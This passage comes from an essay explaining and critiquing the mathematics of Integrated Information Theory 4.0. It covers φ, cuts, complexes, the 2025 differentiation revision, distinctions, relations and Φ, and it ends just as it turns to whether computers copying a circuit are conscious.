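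The cuts have to be directional because a part of a system must both affect the rest and be affected by it. Suppose a third unit, C, copies B but sends nothing back. Cutting all the connections between C and the pair would destroy information, because C would lose its input, and ABC would look integrated. Cutting only C's outputs destroys none, so ABC has a φ of zero. In general, φ is zero unless every unit can influence every other, directly or through intermediate units.

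Dividing by the number of connections prevents the method from always selecting small cuts. Suppose a system has two groups of five units, with only weak links between the groups. Cutting all the inputs that one group receives from the other affects up to 25 connections, whereas cutting all the inputs that one unit receives from the other units affects at most nine. The larger cut may well have a larger total effect, even though it runs along the system's *fault line*, where the parts interact only weakly.

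*System Integrated Information* proves that the divisor is the largest loss a cut could cause. When noise replaces a unit's inputs from k other units, the unit's new probability is an average over 2ᵏ input combinations, one of which is the actual combination. The average can't be smaller than the original probability divided by 2ᵏ, so the logarithm can't exceed k. Adding this up over all the affected units gives one ibit for each possible connection, whether or not it exists.

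Fault lines reduce φ, as a comparison of three four-unit networks shows. In a symmetric ring with no fault line, φ is 0.34, or 48 per cent of the intrinsic information. In a network of two tightly linked pairs with weak links between them, it is 0.15, or 21 per cent. When three units interact strongly and the fourth is only weakly attached, φ is 0.06, or 10 per cent.

IIT uses the loss per connection only to choose the cut. The value of φ is the total loss across that cut, which is not always the smallest total loss available. In the two groups of five, suppose the larger cut causes a loss of 1.0 ibit and the smaller one 0.8. IIT chooses the larger cut because its loss per connection is 0.04, against 0.09 for the smaller one, so φ is 1.0. This fits poorly with the principle that "nothing exists more than the least it exists". IIT's proponents can reply that the weakest link is the one with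 the smallest loss for its size, but the principle includes no adjustment for size.

More strangely, the rule for ties between cuts doubles the pair's φ when A and B are exactly equally reliable. When several cuts have the same loss per connection, Albantakis and colleagues choose the one with the largest total loss. Suppose that B became as reliable as A, so that each copied the other with probability 0.9. The loss would be 0.69 for either single cut and 1.37 for the double cut, so all three would tie at 0.69 per connection, and φ would be 1.37. With B's reliability at 0.89, φ is 0.67, and at 0.91 it is 0.69. Exact equality must be rare in nature, but a measure of how much something exists should not jump at a single point.

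### From φ to a complex

A alone has a φ of zero. Its next state depends on B and not on its own present state, so it has no power over itself. The same is true of B alone. The pair has a higher φ than either unit alone, and it is the complex.

The values are closer in the three-unit example of Albantakis and colleagues, where integrated information is 0.17 for aB, 0.13 for aBC and 0.04 for a alone. The cause state and effect state of aB are both Ab, and its weakest cut is through the connection from a to B.

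The researcher then sets the complex aside and repeats the search among the remaining units, here just C. Units that already belong to a complex still count as background. Tononi and Boly describe a large system as "condensing" in this way into non-overlapping complexes. They call the first one the *main complex*.

In *System Integrated Information*, a network of eight units condenses into three complexes:

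- F, a single unit with a strong connection to itself, has a φ of 0.49.
- ABCDE, five units in a ring of strong connections, has a φ of 0.12.
- GH, two noisy units that mainly affect each other, has a φ of 0.06.

The ring shows why a larger set can have a higher φ than a smaller one. As units are added one at a time, starting from A, the intrinsic information rises at every step, but φ stays low up to ABCD because the last unit added is always easy to cut off. Adding E closes the ring and raises φ. Adding F, G or H would create a new fault line and lower φ again.

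F has the highest φ even though it is a single unit. This does not make it the most conscious, because IIT measures the quantity of consciousness by Φ, the sum over the whole cause–effect structure. But φ alone determines which sets exist, so a large set is a complex only if it has a higher φ than each of its own members and its neighbours. If a unit inside the ring had a φ of 0.49 by itself, the five-unit complex would not exist, however rich its structure.

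### Why some unpredictability is now required

Under the 2023 measure, a candidate could score highest by being perfectly predictable. In *Intrinsic cause-effect power*, Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2025) changed this. They consider a single unit that always copies its own state. An experimenter can set it to ON or OFF and see that its state makes a difference. But if it is ON and nobody interferes, it can only stay ON. Mayner and colleagues conclude that it has no alternatives of its own, so it cannot make a difference to itself.

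They rename the old measure *intrinsic specification* and add a second quantity, *intrinsic differentiation*, which measures how far the system leaves other outcomes open:

differentiation = −log₂ p(selected state | current state)

Differentiation is zero when the selected state is certain and grows as that state becomes less probable. Intrinsic information is now calculated separately for cause and effect, each time as the smaller of specification and differentiation, and the smaller of the two results is the overall value. φ can't exceed this value.

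In the two-unit example, specification is still 1.10, but differentiation is −log₂ 0.72 = 0.47, so intrinsic information falls from 1.10 to 0.47. This is slightly less than the loss of 0.49 across the weakest cut, so φ also falls to 0.47. The pair is still the complex, but differentiation now determines its φ instead of the loss across the weakest cut.

If A and B copied each other perfectly, the change would be much larger. The 2023 measure gives this pair 2 ibits of intrinsic information and, under the rule for tied cuts, a φ of 2. The revised measure gives zero for both. The deterministic four-unit system also drops from 4 ibits to zero. This reverses the conclusion in *System Integrated Information* that high determinism was necessary for a high φ.

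A system that is almost deterministic can still be a complex. If each unit in the pair copied the other with probability 0.99, φ would be 1.93 under the old measure and 0.03 under the new one, which is still enough if no overlapping set has a higher φ. Differentiation also adds up across units. Thirty units, each 99 per cent predictable, have a combined differentiation of about 0.43.

Both φ and intrinsic information peak when a system is neither fully deterministic nor fully random. For a single unit that keeps its state with probability p, Mayner and colleagues find that φ peaks at 0.427 when p is 0.744. They also study systems in which one next state is the most likely and the others share the remaining probability equally. For two units, intrinsic information peaks at about 0.75, when the most likely state has a probability of about 0.60. In larger systems the peak is higher and occurs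 at a lower probability, so the new requirement does not prevent large systems from having high intrinsic information.

The argument about the copying unit is open to question. IIT measures the unit's power by comparing its actual state with the other state an experimenter could have put it in. By that standard, being ON makes a large difference to what happens next. The revision keeps this comparison for specification, but for differentiation it requires that other outcomes could follow from the *same* current state. Someone could reasonably hold that comparing the unit's two possible states is enough, since a switch that always works seems to have more control over a lamp than one that works three times in four.

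The revision also makes the existence of consciousness depend on unpredictability. If the smallest units in nature are deterministic, no set of them can be a complex. Mayner and colleagues point out that larger units could still be unpredictable, because one state of a large unit can cover many states of its parts. For example, "OFF" might cover two arrangements of the parts, one leading to ON and the other to OFF, so the large unit's state alone doesn't determine which follows. But in a deterministic world, the parts are in only one of those arrangements, and only one outcome is possible. Calling the unpredictability "intrinsic" then requires Tononi and Boly's view that such units have no internal structure from the complex's own perspective.

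### How large are the units, and how long are the time steps?

So far the units and time steps have been given, but IIT has to select both, as well as the states. Albantakis and colleagues give the example of a researcher counting a neuron's spikes over a tenth of a second, who could distinguish only "none" from "any" or record every number from 0 to 255.

These choices make up the *grain*, and the right grain is the one that gives the complex the highest φ. Marshall and colleagues worked out how to compare grains in 2024. They combine several small *micro units* into a *macro unit*, calculate a transition matrix for the macro units, and find φ as usual.

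A macro unit must be integrated; otherwise a researcher could create a complex by grouping unrelated parts. It must be "maximally irreducible within", meaning that when tested as a candidate system it has a higher φ than any system made from a subset of its parts. Its φ does not have to exceed that of larger or partly overlapping sets, because the unit exists as part of a complex and not as a complex itself. Among the groupings that pass this test, IIT uses the one that maximizes the φ of the whole complex, even if a different grouping would give the individual units higher φ.

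For longer time steps, the researcher sorts whole sequences of micro states into two macro states. The number of possible mappings grows extremely fast with the number of steps. Two on–off units have 16 possible sequences over two steps, which can form two groups in 32,767 ways. Over three steps, they have 64 sequences and about nine billion billion possible mappings. IIT again selects the mapping that gives the complex the highest φ.

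Marshall and colleagues showed that a coarser description of a system can have a higher φ than a finer one. In one of their examples, two micro units behave roughly like AND gates. When both are ON, each stays ON with probability 1 − p. When both are OFF, each turns ON with the small probability p, and if only one is ON, the other's probability of turning ON rises by only 0.01. The macro unit α counts as ON only when both micro units are ON. At p = 0.05, α had a higher φ than the two micro units.

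Mayner and colleagues repeated the calculation with their revised measure. They found that α wins only when p is between 0.096 and 0.5, so it loses to the micro units in the original example. It loses because it is too predictable. At p = 0.05, if the three micro states behind an OFF macro unit have equal weight, the unit stays OFF about 99.7 per cent of the time, which leaves almost no differentiation.

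Macro units can still win, which IIT needs if the units of human consciousness are neurons or groups of neurons. But the example shows that changing the formula can change which units IIT counts as real.

### Do the postulates fix the mathematics?

Tononi and Boly want only one mathematical formulation to fit the postulates. Each experience is unambiguously what it is, so its physical counterpart must be unambiguous too. If two formulas fitted the postulates equally well but picked out different complexes, there would be no principled way to decide which complex was conscious.

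The best support for uniqueness is a proof that Barbosa and colleagues published in 2020. It concerns the *intrinsic difference*, the measure behind the formula for ii. As Albantakis and colleagues summarize the result, this is the only measure with three properties:

- *Causality*: it is zero if and only if the system makes no difference.
- *Intrinsicality*: it increases when the system gains units without noise, and decreases when it gains units that contribute only noise.
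- *Specificity*: it reflects the system's power over one specific state.

This removes a lot of freedom, but only for someone who accepts the three properties. The intrinsicality postulate requires a system to take and make a difference within itself, but that does not obviously imply that adding a noisy unit should lower the system's score rather than leave it unchanged. The proof also fits the effect side better than the cause side. Albantakis and colleagues acknowledge that the cause formula is "not strictly equivalent" to an intrinsic difference, because its selectivity comes from Bayes' rule.

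The 2025 revision creates a larger problem because the smaller of differentiation and specification does not have all three properties, even though both are based on the intrinsic difference. Adding a perfectly reliable unit to the two-unit example would raise its specification but leave its differentiation at 0.47, so its intrinsic information would not increase, although the second property requires it to. The first property holds only if a perfectly reliable system makes no difference to itself, which is the disputed claim about the copying unit. Tononi and Boly still cite the 2020 proof when they call intrinsic information unique, and they add that it now requires differentiation. They would need a new proof for the revised measure.

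Differentiation and specification could also be multiplied. The product would still be zero for complete certainty and complete randomness, but it would be 0.52 instead of 0.47 for the two-unit example. Mayner and colleagues take the smaller of the two values because of the principle of minimal existence. Specification, however, is a product of selectivity and informativeness. The proof can justify that product, but the postulates alone do not explain why selectivity and informativeness should be multiplied while differentiation and specification are compared.

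IIT's proponents have yet to prove that there is always a single set with the highest φ, and symmetrical systems can produce ties. For example, a ring of 100 identical units, all in the same state, contains 100 different stretches of ten units. If stretches of that length have the highest φ, each one overlaps others with the same value.

*System Integrated Information* handles ties between overlapping sets by ruling out all the tied sets, on the grounds that none of them is definite, and continuing the search without them. This avoids an arbitrary choice, but it can select a set with a lower value. Suppose AB and BC tie at 0.30 and ABC has 0.20. AB and BC are both ruled out, and ABC becomes the complex. If AB then rose to 0.301, AB would be the complex and C would be left out. So ABC exists only because two sets that "exist more" happen to be equal, which is hard to reconcile with the principle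 of maximal existence.

If several cause or effect states share the highest intrinsic information, IIT uses the one that gives the system the highest φ or, if they still tie, the highest Φ. Albantakis and colleagues expect that any remaining ties will generally be between structures that are identical from the system's own perspective, and such ties would be harmless.

Ties were a more serious problem in version 3.0. *Computing Integrated Information* (2016) showed that a mechanism could have several equally irreducible causes, each with a different probability distribution. Φ depended on the distribution, so its value could change depending on which one a researcher picked. Kleiner and Tull suggested that reformulating the algorithm in category theory might remove the ambiguity.

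Besides the rules for ties, version 4.0 changed when integration is tested. In version 3.0, a researcher unfolded a candidate's whole structure before testing whether the candidate was integrated. The test now comes first and uses φ alone, much as it did in version 2.0. The older method also tended to choose cuts that separated single units from the rest, so the current one adjusts for the number of connections. A system now also selects one specific cause and one specific effect instead of specifying whole distributions.

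Most of these changes are improvements, and young theories normally revise their formulas. But the wording of the postulates barely changed between 2023 and 2025, while the φ of two units that copy each other perfectly fell from 2 to 0. The postulates were evidently compatible with both formulas, or at least seemed so to the people who know them best. Albantakis and colleagues list as an open question whether the translation from axioms to postulates is "sound and unique", and the same question applies to the step from postulates to formulas.

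## How does composition produce distinctions and relations?

Researchers use the first four postulates to identify a complex and the fifth, composition, to unfold its cause–effect structure, one subset of units at a time. A subset in its current state is a *mechanism*, and the units over which it specifies a cause or an effect are its *purview*. A mechanism together with an irreducible cause and effect is a *distinction*, and an overlap among these causes and effects is a *relation*.

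### Why examine every subset?

The analysis has to include groups of units as well as single units, because some effects belong only to groups. Suppose unit C turns ON when exactly one of A and B is ON. If we know the state of only one of them, and the other is equally likely to be ON or OFF, we can't predict C any better than chance, so A and B have an effect on C only as a pair.

The whole system is not enough either, because its effect is a single state of all its units, with no component for any smaller group. Albantakis and colleagues give an example with three units, a, b and c. If a mechanism specifies the next state of all three together, but none specifies the state of any single unit, the single units do not exist from the system's own perspective. If there are mechanisms for each single unit but none for all three together, the triplet does not exist from that perspective. With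 mechanisms for the single units and the triplet but not for any pair, the units still have no order. They have an order when there are also mechanisms for ab and bc but not for ac, because b then belongs to two pairs, while a and c belong to one each.

Researchers have no rule for predicting which subsets will matter, so they have to test all of them. The tests use the same postulates as before, except for composition, because a mechanism is itself a component of the structure and cannot have components of its own (Barbosa, Marshall and colleagues, 2021, *Mechanism Integrated Information*).

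### Testing one mechanism

In the two-unit example, A copies B with probability 0.9, and B copies A with probability 0.8. A is currently ON and B is OFF. To test A alone, the researcher removes B's influence by averaging over B's possible states. In larger systems, the researcher averages separately for each connection. Otherwise, if a unit outside the mechanism influenced two purview units, their states would be correlated, and the correlation would look like an effect of the mechanism.

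A has three candidate effect purviews: {A}, {B} and {A,B}. For each one, the researcher finds the state with the most intrinsic information, using the same formula as for whole systems:

- Over {B}, A specifies ON. The probability is 0.8 against a chance level of 0.5, so the intrinsic information is 0.8 × log₂(0.8 / 0.5) = 0.54.
- Over {A}, it specifies nothing, because A's next state depends only on B.
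- Over {A,B}, the probability of B being ON and A being in either particular state is 0.4 against 0.25, which gives 0.4 × log₂(0.4 / 0.25) = 0.27. Including A in the purview halves the selectivity and adds no information.

The next step, as for whole systems, is to find the minimum partition. Barbosa and colleagues allow only "disintegrating" partitions, which either split the mechanism into at least two parts or separate all of it from the whole purview. Otherwise, a researcher could leave a mechanism intact and cut it off from just one unit of a three-unit purview, and the loss would reflect only its power over that unit. Since A is a single unit, the only permitted partition separates it from the whole purview, so φ equals the intrinsic information, which is 0.54 over {B} and 0.27 over {A,B}. In IIT, a mechanism's effect is the one over the purview with the highest φ, so A's effect is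 "B ON".

The search for a cause works the same way and again selects "B ON", with a φ of 0.9 × log₂(0.9 / 0.5) = 0.76. A distinction's φ is the smaller of its cause and effect values, so A's φ is 0.54.

The order of these steps has changed since 2021. Barbosa and colleagues chose the state for which the cut made the most difference, whether the cut raised or lowered that state's probability. Albantakis and colleagues choose the state before making any cut, because a mechanism's effect should not depend on how someone might divide it. They also require the mechanism to make its effect state more probable. This seems right, since it would be odd to call a state the effect of something that made it less likely.

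| Mechanism | Cause | Effect | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (ON) | B ON, 0.76 | B ON, 0.54 | 0.54 |
| B (OFF) | A OFF, 0.54 | A OFF, 0.76 | 0.54 |
| A and B together | Reducible | Reducible | 0 |

A and B together produce their selected effect, A OFF and B ON, with probability 0.72. Splitting the mechanism so that A affects only B and B affects only A does not change this probability (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72), so the pair does not produce a distinction.

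The pair qualifies as a complex, with a φ of 0.49, because testing for a complex requires cutting at least one of the two connections, and either cut does damage. It still fails the test for a mechanism, which checks whether A and B do anything jointly that they don't already do separately. They don't in this system, because no unit receives input from both.

### Agreement with the whole

A distinction must also be *congruent*, meaning its cause and effect match the states that the complex as a whole selects. The pair selects "A OFF, B ON" as both its cause and its effect, so both distinctions are congruent.

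A mechanism can specify a different state from the one its complex specifies when a stronger influence outweighs its own. Suppose C turns ON with probability 0.9 if A and B are both ON, 0.7 if only B is, 0.3 if only A is, and 0.1 if neither is. A is ON and B is OFF, so C will probably be OFF, and suppose the whole complex specifies "C OFF". Averaged over B's two states, the probability that C turns ON is 0.6 if A is ON and 0.4 if A is OFF. A alone therefore specifies "C ON", and IIT drops this distinction because it doesn't match the state the complex specifies.

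Albantakis and colleagues justify this by the information postulate. A complex selects one cause–effect state, just as an experience is "this one", so a distinction that specifies a different state cannot be part of it. The rule is reasonable, but the axiom doesn't require it, because an experience could be specific as a whole and still contain components that conflict with each other. A's influence on C is also real in IIT's own operational sense, since an experimenter could detect it by manipulating A.

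From this rule, Tononi and Boly predict that neurons whose causes and effects are inconsistent with those of the main complex should add nothing to the experience, even if they lie in the right part of the cortex. This could apply during a dream, when some neurons may respond to outside sounds or lights in a way that doesn't fit the dream. It could also apply in binocular rivalry, where each eye receives a different image and the person sees mostly one at a time, while some neurons may still respond to the other. Evidence that such neurons did add something would count against the rule, though a researcher would first have to establish what the main complex selects.

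### Relations and their faces

Two or more distinctions are related if they all specify the same state for at least one unit. That unit can belong to each distinction's cause, its effect or both. Each combination of causes and effects that overlap in this way is a *face* of the relation, so a relation between two distinctions can have up to 3 × 3 = 9 faces. A single distinction can also have a *self-relation*, if its cause and effect overlap.

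The 2023 paper gives this formula for the φ of a relation:

φ(relation) = |O| × min [ φ(d) / |C(d) ∪ E(d)| ]

O is the set of units that the relation's faces cover, each in a particular state. C(d) and E(d) are the cause and effect of a distinction d, and the bars denote the number of units, so the fraction is the distinction's φ per unit. A unit that appears in the same state in both the cause and the effect counts once, but a unit that is ON in one and OFF in the other counts twice. The formula multiplies the smallest φ per unit among the related distinctions by the number of shared units.

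No two distinctions overlap in the running example, so this example uses two invented ones, P and Q. P has a φ of 0.4, and its cause and effect are both "A ON, B ON". Q has a φ of 0.3, its cause is "B ON, C OFF", and its effect is "C OFF". They overlap on B because both specify it as ON. P has 0.4 / 2 = 0.2 per unit and Q has 0.3 / 2 = 0.15. The relation's φ is the number of shared units times the smaller of these values, or 1 × 0.15 = 0.15. The relation has three faces, because Q's cause overlaps with P's cause, with P's effect, and with both together. If Q specified B as OFF, there would be no relation.

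P also has a self-relation over both of its units, with a φ of 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. Q's self-relation covers only C, and its φ is 0.15.

Finding a relation's weakest cut requires no search, because removing any distinction breaks the relation. By the principle of minimal existence, the distinction that contributes least sets the relation's φ. The relation's φ therefore can't exceed the lowest φ among its distinctions.

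The formula's weak point is that it spreads a distinction's φ evenly over its units. P might determine B almost completely and A only slightly, but each unit would still count for 0.2. An earlier version of the theory measured how much each distinction specified over the overlap itself. Albantakis and colleagues dropped that step, arguing that a distinction is irreducible and contributes its whole φ, weighted by the extent of the overlap. But if a distinction has no parts, it is hard to see why half of its φ should belong to half of its units. The even split looks more like a convenience than a requirement of the postulates.

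### Adding up Φ

The distinctions and relations together form the complex's cause–effect structure, or *Φ-structure*. The sum of their φ values is the *structure integrated information*, written Φ, which according to IIT measures the quantity of consciousness.

In the two-unit example, A's cause and effect are both "B ON", so A's distinction has a self-relation with a φ of 0.54. B's distinction has a self-relation over "A OFF" with the same φ. The two distinctions share no unit, so there is no relation between them. Φ is 4 × 0.54, which comes to 2.17 when calculated from the unrounded value. These figures use the 2023 formulas, which do not include the differentiation requirement that IIT's proponents later added for whole systems.

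The φ that selects the complex is the loss at the system's weakest cut, whereas Φ is calculated without cutting the whole system. Two systems can therefore have the same φ but very different values of Φ. Albantakis and colleagues describe electronic counters that open a tollbooth gate after eight coins. Two of these counters have three internal units each, behave identically and have a φ of 2, but their Φ values are 21.01 and 3.64 because their units interact differently.

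In a ring of six units, each unit copies the one before it with probability 0.98, and only the first, A, is ON. The ring is a complex with a φ of 1.74, but its Φ is only 7.65 because it has few distinctions and relations. No unit receives input from two others, so there are only six distinctions, one for each unit, with a φ of 0.96 each. Each unit has its cause in the unit before it and its effect in the unit after it, so the distinctions of units two places apart overlap on the unit between them. Two of these six overlaps are not relations, because one distinction specifies the shared unit as ON and the other as OFF. The other four are relations with a φ of 0.48 each.

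These small structures raise a problem about unity. The composition axiom describes experience as distinctions together with relations "that bind them together". But no relation connects the two distinctions in the two-unit example, and the ring's six distinctions fall into three unconnected groups. IIT's proponents can reply that a complex's unity comes from its φ, which they establish before unfolding its cause–effect structure. This reply is consistent with the postulates, but the identity claim requires the cause–effect structure to account for every property of an experience. In these systems, nothing in the list of distinctions and relations seems to account for why the unconnected distinctions belong to one experience. The problem may not arise in densely connected systems, where most distinctions overlap with others.

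Another possible problem is that Φ counts the same causal power more than once. In the two-unit example, half of Φ comes from self-relations, whose values repeat those of the distinctions. Tononi and Boly hold that overlaps capture irreducibility beyond that of the distinctions. This is plausible for P and Q, because neither distinction alone includes the fact that both specify B. It is harder to see what a self-relation adds when a distinction's cause and effect are identical, since the distinction already specifies both.

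### How many components can there be?

A complex of n units has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty subsets, and each can give at most one distinction. Each non-empty set of distinctions can then give at most one relation, which is a self-relation if the set contains only one distinction. A complex can therefore have at most 2^(2ⁿ − 1) − 1 relations.

| Units | Most distinctions | Most relations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 7 |
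| 3 | 7 | 127 |
| 4 | 15 | 32,767 |

The two-unit example has two distinctions and two relations, well below the maximum. The number of relations would reach its maximum only if every subset produced a distinction, each distinction had a self-relation, and all the distinctions shared a unit in the same state.

A system of six units can have at most 63 distinctions and about nine billion billion relations. Albantakis and colleagues analysed a six-unit lattice whose units have different but overlapping inputs and outputs. The lattice had 27 distinctions, more than 1.5 million relations and a Φ of 11,452, about 1,500 times that of the ring.

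Relations account for nearly all of that total, so the supposed quantity of consciousness depends heavily on how IIT defines a relation. It also depends on which distinctions pass the tests. In the preprint, the same example had 24 distinctions and a Φ of 6,747. The published version has three more distinctions and a Φ 70 per cent higher. When many distinctions already share a unit, adding another that includes the unit roughly doubles the number of relations over it.

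Researchers can calculate the sum without listing the relations. For each unit in a given state, they rank the distinctions that include it by φ per unit. Suppose three distinctions share one unit and have φ values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 per unit. They form three pairs and one triple. The lowest-ranked distinction sets the value of the two pairs and the triple that include it, so these contribute 3 × 0.1. The remaining pair contributes 0.2, for a total of 0.5. The same method works for larger overlaps, because a relation over two units appears once in each unit's sum. Researchers have to add self-relations separately, but there is at most one for each distinction.

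This shortcut helps only once the distinctions are known. Finding them still requires testing every subset against every purview and partition, which is impossible for a system the size of a brain.

### Picking out one content

A *sub-structure*, or *Φ-fold*, is any subset of the distinctions and relations in a cause–effect structure. According to IIT, the contents of an experience correspond to sub-structures. For the person in the bedroom, the book is one content and the hand lying on it is another.

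The simplest sub-structure is a single distinction with all the relations that involve it. Albantakis and colleagues call those relations the distinction's *context*. A *compound* sub-structure combines the distinctions of a chosen group of units and their contexts. An experimenter can affect a compound sub-structure by manipulating those units. A *content* sub-structure is a set of highly interrelated distinctions, whichever units they come from.

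A unit that is OFF still helps to determine the experience, provided it can change state. In an example system of five units, when unit E is ON, there are 23 distinctions and 13,740 relations, and Φ is 22.26. Switching E to OFF leaves the number of distinctions unchanged but alters several of their purviews and φ values, and Φ falls somewhat because there are fewer relations. Fixing E permanently at OFF instead reduces the complex to the other four units, with 14 distinctions and a Φ of 3.35.

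People pick out contents by attending to them. Albantakis and colleagues argue that attention acts on groups of neurons and highlights all the distinctions and relations associated with them. The book, or even a small spot on its cover, therefore corresponds to many distinctions and relations. This would explain why nobody can find an elementary distinction by introspection.

It is less clear where one content ends and the next begins. IIT sets no threshold for "highly interrelated", and it has no rule for selecting contents by finding a maximum, as it has for complexes and purviews. IIT's proponents could consistently accept this and say that every sub-structure exists, whether or not anyone singles it out. But the book seems to stand out from the bed as a definite thing, so they would still need to explain what is special about the sub-structures people notice.

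### Does the whole come before its parts?

Some psychologists and philosophers reject the idea that experience is built from components. In the early twentieth century, the Gestalt psychologists argued against explaining perception as an assembly of elementary sensations. A grey square looks lighter on a black background than on a white one, so its appearance seems to depend on the whole scene. A holist concludes that the scene comes first and that we abstract the square's appearance from it afterwards.

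IIT's proponents agree that distinctions are not small experiences that join up to make a larger one, because the integration axiom rules that out. They identify the complex before its components, and they keep only the components that are consistent with the whole. Contrast effects are not a problem for them either, because a different background means different distinctions, and therefore a different context for the square.

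IIT allows two different experiences to share a component. If B were ON in the two-unit example, A would still have "B ON" as its cause and effect, with a φ of 0.54 and the same self-relation. The complex would select "A ON, B ON", which agrees with A's cause and effect, and B's distinction would specify "A ON" instead of "A OFF". B's half of the structure would change completely without affecting A's half. A strict holist would deny that this could happen in an experience, on the grounds that changing any part changes every other part.

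Introspection probably can't settle this. Someone who looks at the book before and after a lamp goes on in the corner might say that the book looks the same, but they could easily miss a slight difference. The conceivability test that Tononi and Boly apply to composition doesn't settle it either, because a scene can have a structure without being built from its parts.

A holist could accept the entire calculation as a description, just as a physicist can describe a complicated wave as a sum of simple ones without thinking that the simple waves existed first. Tononi and Boly can't treat distinctions this way, because they hold that the unfolded structure is what genuinely exists and that the set of units is only its "folded" summary. They therefore need to show that distinctions and relations explain why particular experiences, such as seeing an extended wall, feel as they do.

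## Why should a structure of causes and effects be an experience?

According to IIT, the structure and the experience are the same thing. Albantakis and colleagues call this an *explanatory identity*. How an experience feels must correspond one-to-one to how the distinctions and relations of its cause–effect structure fit together, and the explanation may not use anything else.

The structure matches the essential properties of experience because the postulates require it to. The accidental properties are a much harder test, because the postulates don't specify them. If the person in the bedroom sees a white wall, its whiteness and extension must both follow from the particular arrangement of this structure's distinctions and relations.

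Tononi and Boly ask what makes a pattern of brain activity mean a friend's face to someone who is dreaming of it. Because IIT bans extra ingredients, the explanation can use only the neurons' connections and their current state, which might last 30 milliseconds. It can't rely on the fact that the active neurons respond to faces, because that describes what they do on occasions other than the dream. Evolution and learning explain how the brain came to have those connections, but they are not part of the experience. IIT also implies that two people with identical patterns of activity would have somewhat different experiences, because no two brains have exactly the same wiring.

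### What matches what

The identity implies several more specific matches:

| In the experience | In the cause–effect structure |
|---|---|
| A content, such as the book | A sub-structure |
| How the experience feels | The arrangement of distinctions and relations |
| The quantity of consciousness | Φ |
| The degree to which a content exists | The degree to which its sub-structure exists |
| Likeness between contents, or between whole experiences | Likeness between sub-structures, or between whole structures |
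| Overall features, such as vividness or the division into senses | Overall features of the structure |

Barrett and colleagues warn against reading a high Φ as simply "more consciousness". They suggest replacing Φ with several quantities, so that conscious states can differ along more than one dimension. This seems sensible, because a person feeling a sharp pain in a dark room may have a more intense experience than a person looking quietly at a valley, whose experience has more detail, and a single sum can't express both differences. Tononi and Boly can assign intensity to some other feature of the structure, but "quantity" then becomes a technical term, and a greater quantity doesn't necessarily mean that a person is more conscious in the everyday sense.

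Tononi and Boly only partly match similarity between experiences to similarity between structures. Orange looks closer to red than to blue, so its sub-structure should be closer to red's than to blue's. Checking this would require a measure of how similar two structures are, which they don't provide.

### Identical, not produced

In IIT, experience comes first, and a cause–effect structure describes it rather than producing it. It describes what the subject knows from within, in terms of manipulation and observation. People who hear the theory explained often ask why such a structure would give rise to experience. Tononi and Boly think this question gets the order wrong, because it assumes that the physical world comes first and experience has to emerge from it.

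They reject correlation too, since a correlation holds between two separate things. But researchers can use parts of IIT without going this far. Barrett and colleagues distinguish "strong" IIT, which identifies experiences with IIT's quantities everywhere in nature, from "weak" IIT, which looks for explanatory correlates of consciousness in particular experimental settings. Weak IIT avoids this metaphysical claim but gives much less reason to draw conclusions about animals or machines that nobody can test in the same way.

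According to Tononi and Boly, the unfolded structure exists, not the bare substrate. They compare the substrate to a packed tent or a zipped file, which is convenient to handle but has to be opened to show what it contains. On this view, the neurons of a person's main complex do not exist as neurons in addition to the experience. When two people talk, one person is speaking to another, and it would be wrong to add that neurons are "speaking" to neurons. This view is meant to give experience a causal role, because if the neurons existed in their own right and did all the causing, there would be nothing left for the experience to cause.

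Comparing unfolding to pitching a tent or unzipping a file doesn't establish that only the unfolded structure exists. A packed tent exists just as much as a pitched one, and a zipped file contains the same information as the full file. Similarly, the transition probability matrix and the current state already determine everything that unfolding reveals. The claim that only the structure exists depends on IIT's view that existing fully means existing for oneself, which Cea and colleagues found hard to reconcile with realism. Someone could reject that view, accept that neurons exist, and still identify the experience with the structure.

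### Does the hard problem come back?

A critic can accept that the question about "giving rise" is badly put and ask instead why this structure feels like anything. Defenders of an identity usually compare it with water and H₂O. Nobody asks why H₂O molecules give rise to water, because a body of these molecules just is water.

Once chemists know how H₂O molecules behave, they can work out why water flows, freezes and boils. A researcher who knew every distinction and relation in a structure might similarly work out that it had the form of an extended space, but it isn't obvious how they could work out that there was something it was like to be that structure. The idea of the structure without the experience contains no evident contradiction, so by IIT's own conceivability test, no one could establish by reasoning alone that the two are identical.

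Tononi and Boly call it a conjecture that a cause–effect structure can fully characterize any experience. They don't try to derive the existence of experience, because the zeroth axiom already asserts it. They ask only which physical description fits it. This sets the hard problem aside rather than solving it, but that may be a reasonable choice. If researchers could account for one accidental property after another with such structures, it would be hard to believe that the matches were coincidences. A dualist could still propose a law of nature linking each structure to a separate experience, but identifying the experience with the structure would have the advantage of needing no such law.

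### Could one structure feel two different ways?

In the *inverted spectrum* thought experiment, two people both call tomatoes red and grass green, but one sees tomatoes the way the other sees grass. The similarities and differences among colours are the same for both people, and only the qualities differ. If this is possible without any difference in causal structure, then the quality of an experience involves more than its causal structure.

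Tononi and Boly reply that their identity is incompatible with such cases. They argue that a hue gets its quality from its own internal structure, not from its position among the other hues, and that each hue should have a sub-structure with a unique composition. Swapping red and green would therefore change the structure. The identity would be in doubt if a good model of the visual cortex gave red and green sub-structures of exactly the same form, but nobody has yet unfolded the sub-structure of a colour. A critic can also raise the hard problem again by saying that even a unique structure might have felt different.

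The two-unit example shows why the uniqueness matters. Switching B to ON changes its distinction from "A OFF" to "A ON", but the φ values and self-relations stay the same, and Φ is still 2.17. The same is true of the other two states, so the four structures differ only in their ON and OFF labels. If only the form of a structure counts, the pair has the same experience in all four states, but if the labels count too, quality depends on more than how the components are arranged. Tononi and Boly treat the causes and effects that different states specify as different, just as experiences differ, but they don't explain how the labels affect what the experience feels like. A large, irregular network would probably have no such symmetry, so this problem may not arise for the brain. But the identity is supposed to hold for every complex, including this pair.

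Another, more practical worry is that introspection describes experience too coarsely to show which structure fits it. For example, "a region with smaller regions inside it" describes both seeing a wall and feeling it with the palm of a hand, so a structure that accounts for this description might fit either experience. IIT's proponents can answer that the complete structures would differ, because colour and touch would each add their own distinctions and relations. They see it as an advantage that unfolding could reveal much finer detail than introspection does, although finer detail is also harder to check against what the experience is like.

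### When a computer copies a circuit

If an experience is a cause–effect structure, two systems can behave identically but differ completely in what they experience. The two tollbooth counters with very different values of Φ were a small example. *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) applied the same reasoning to computers.

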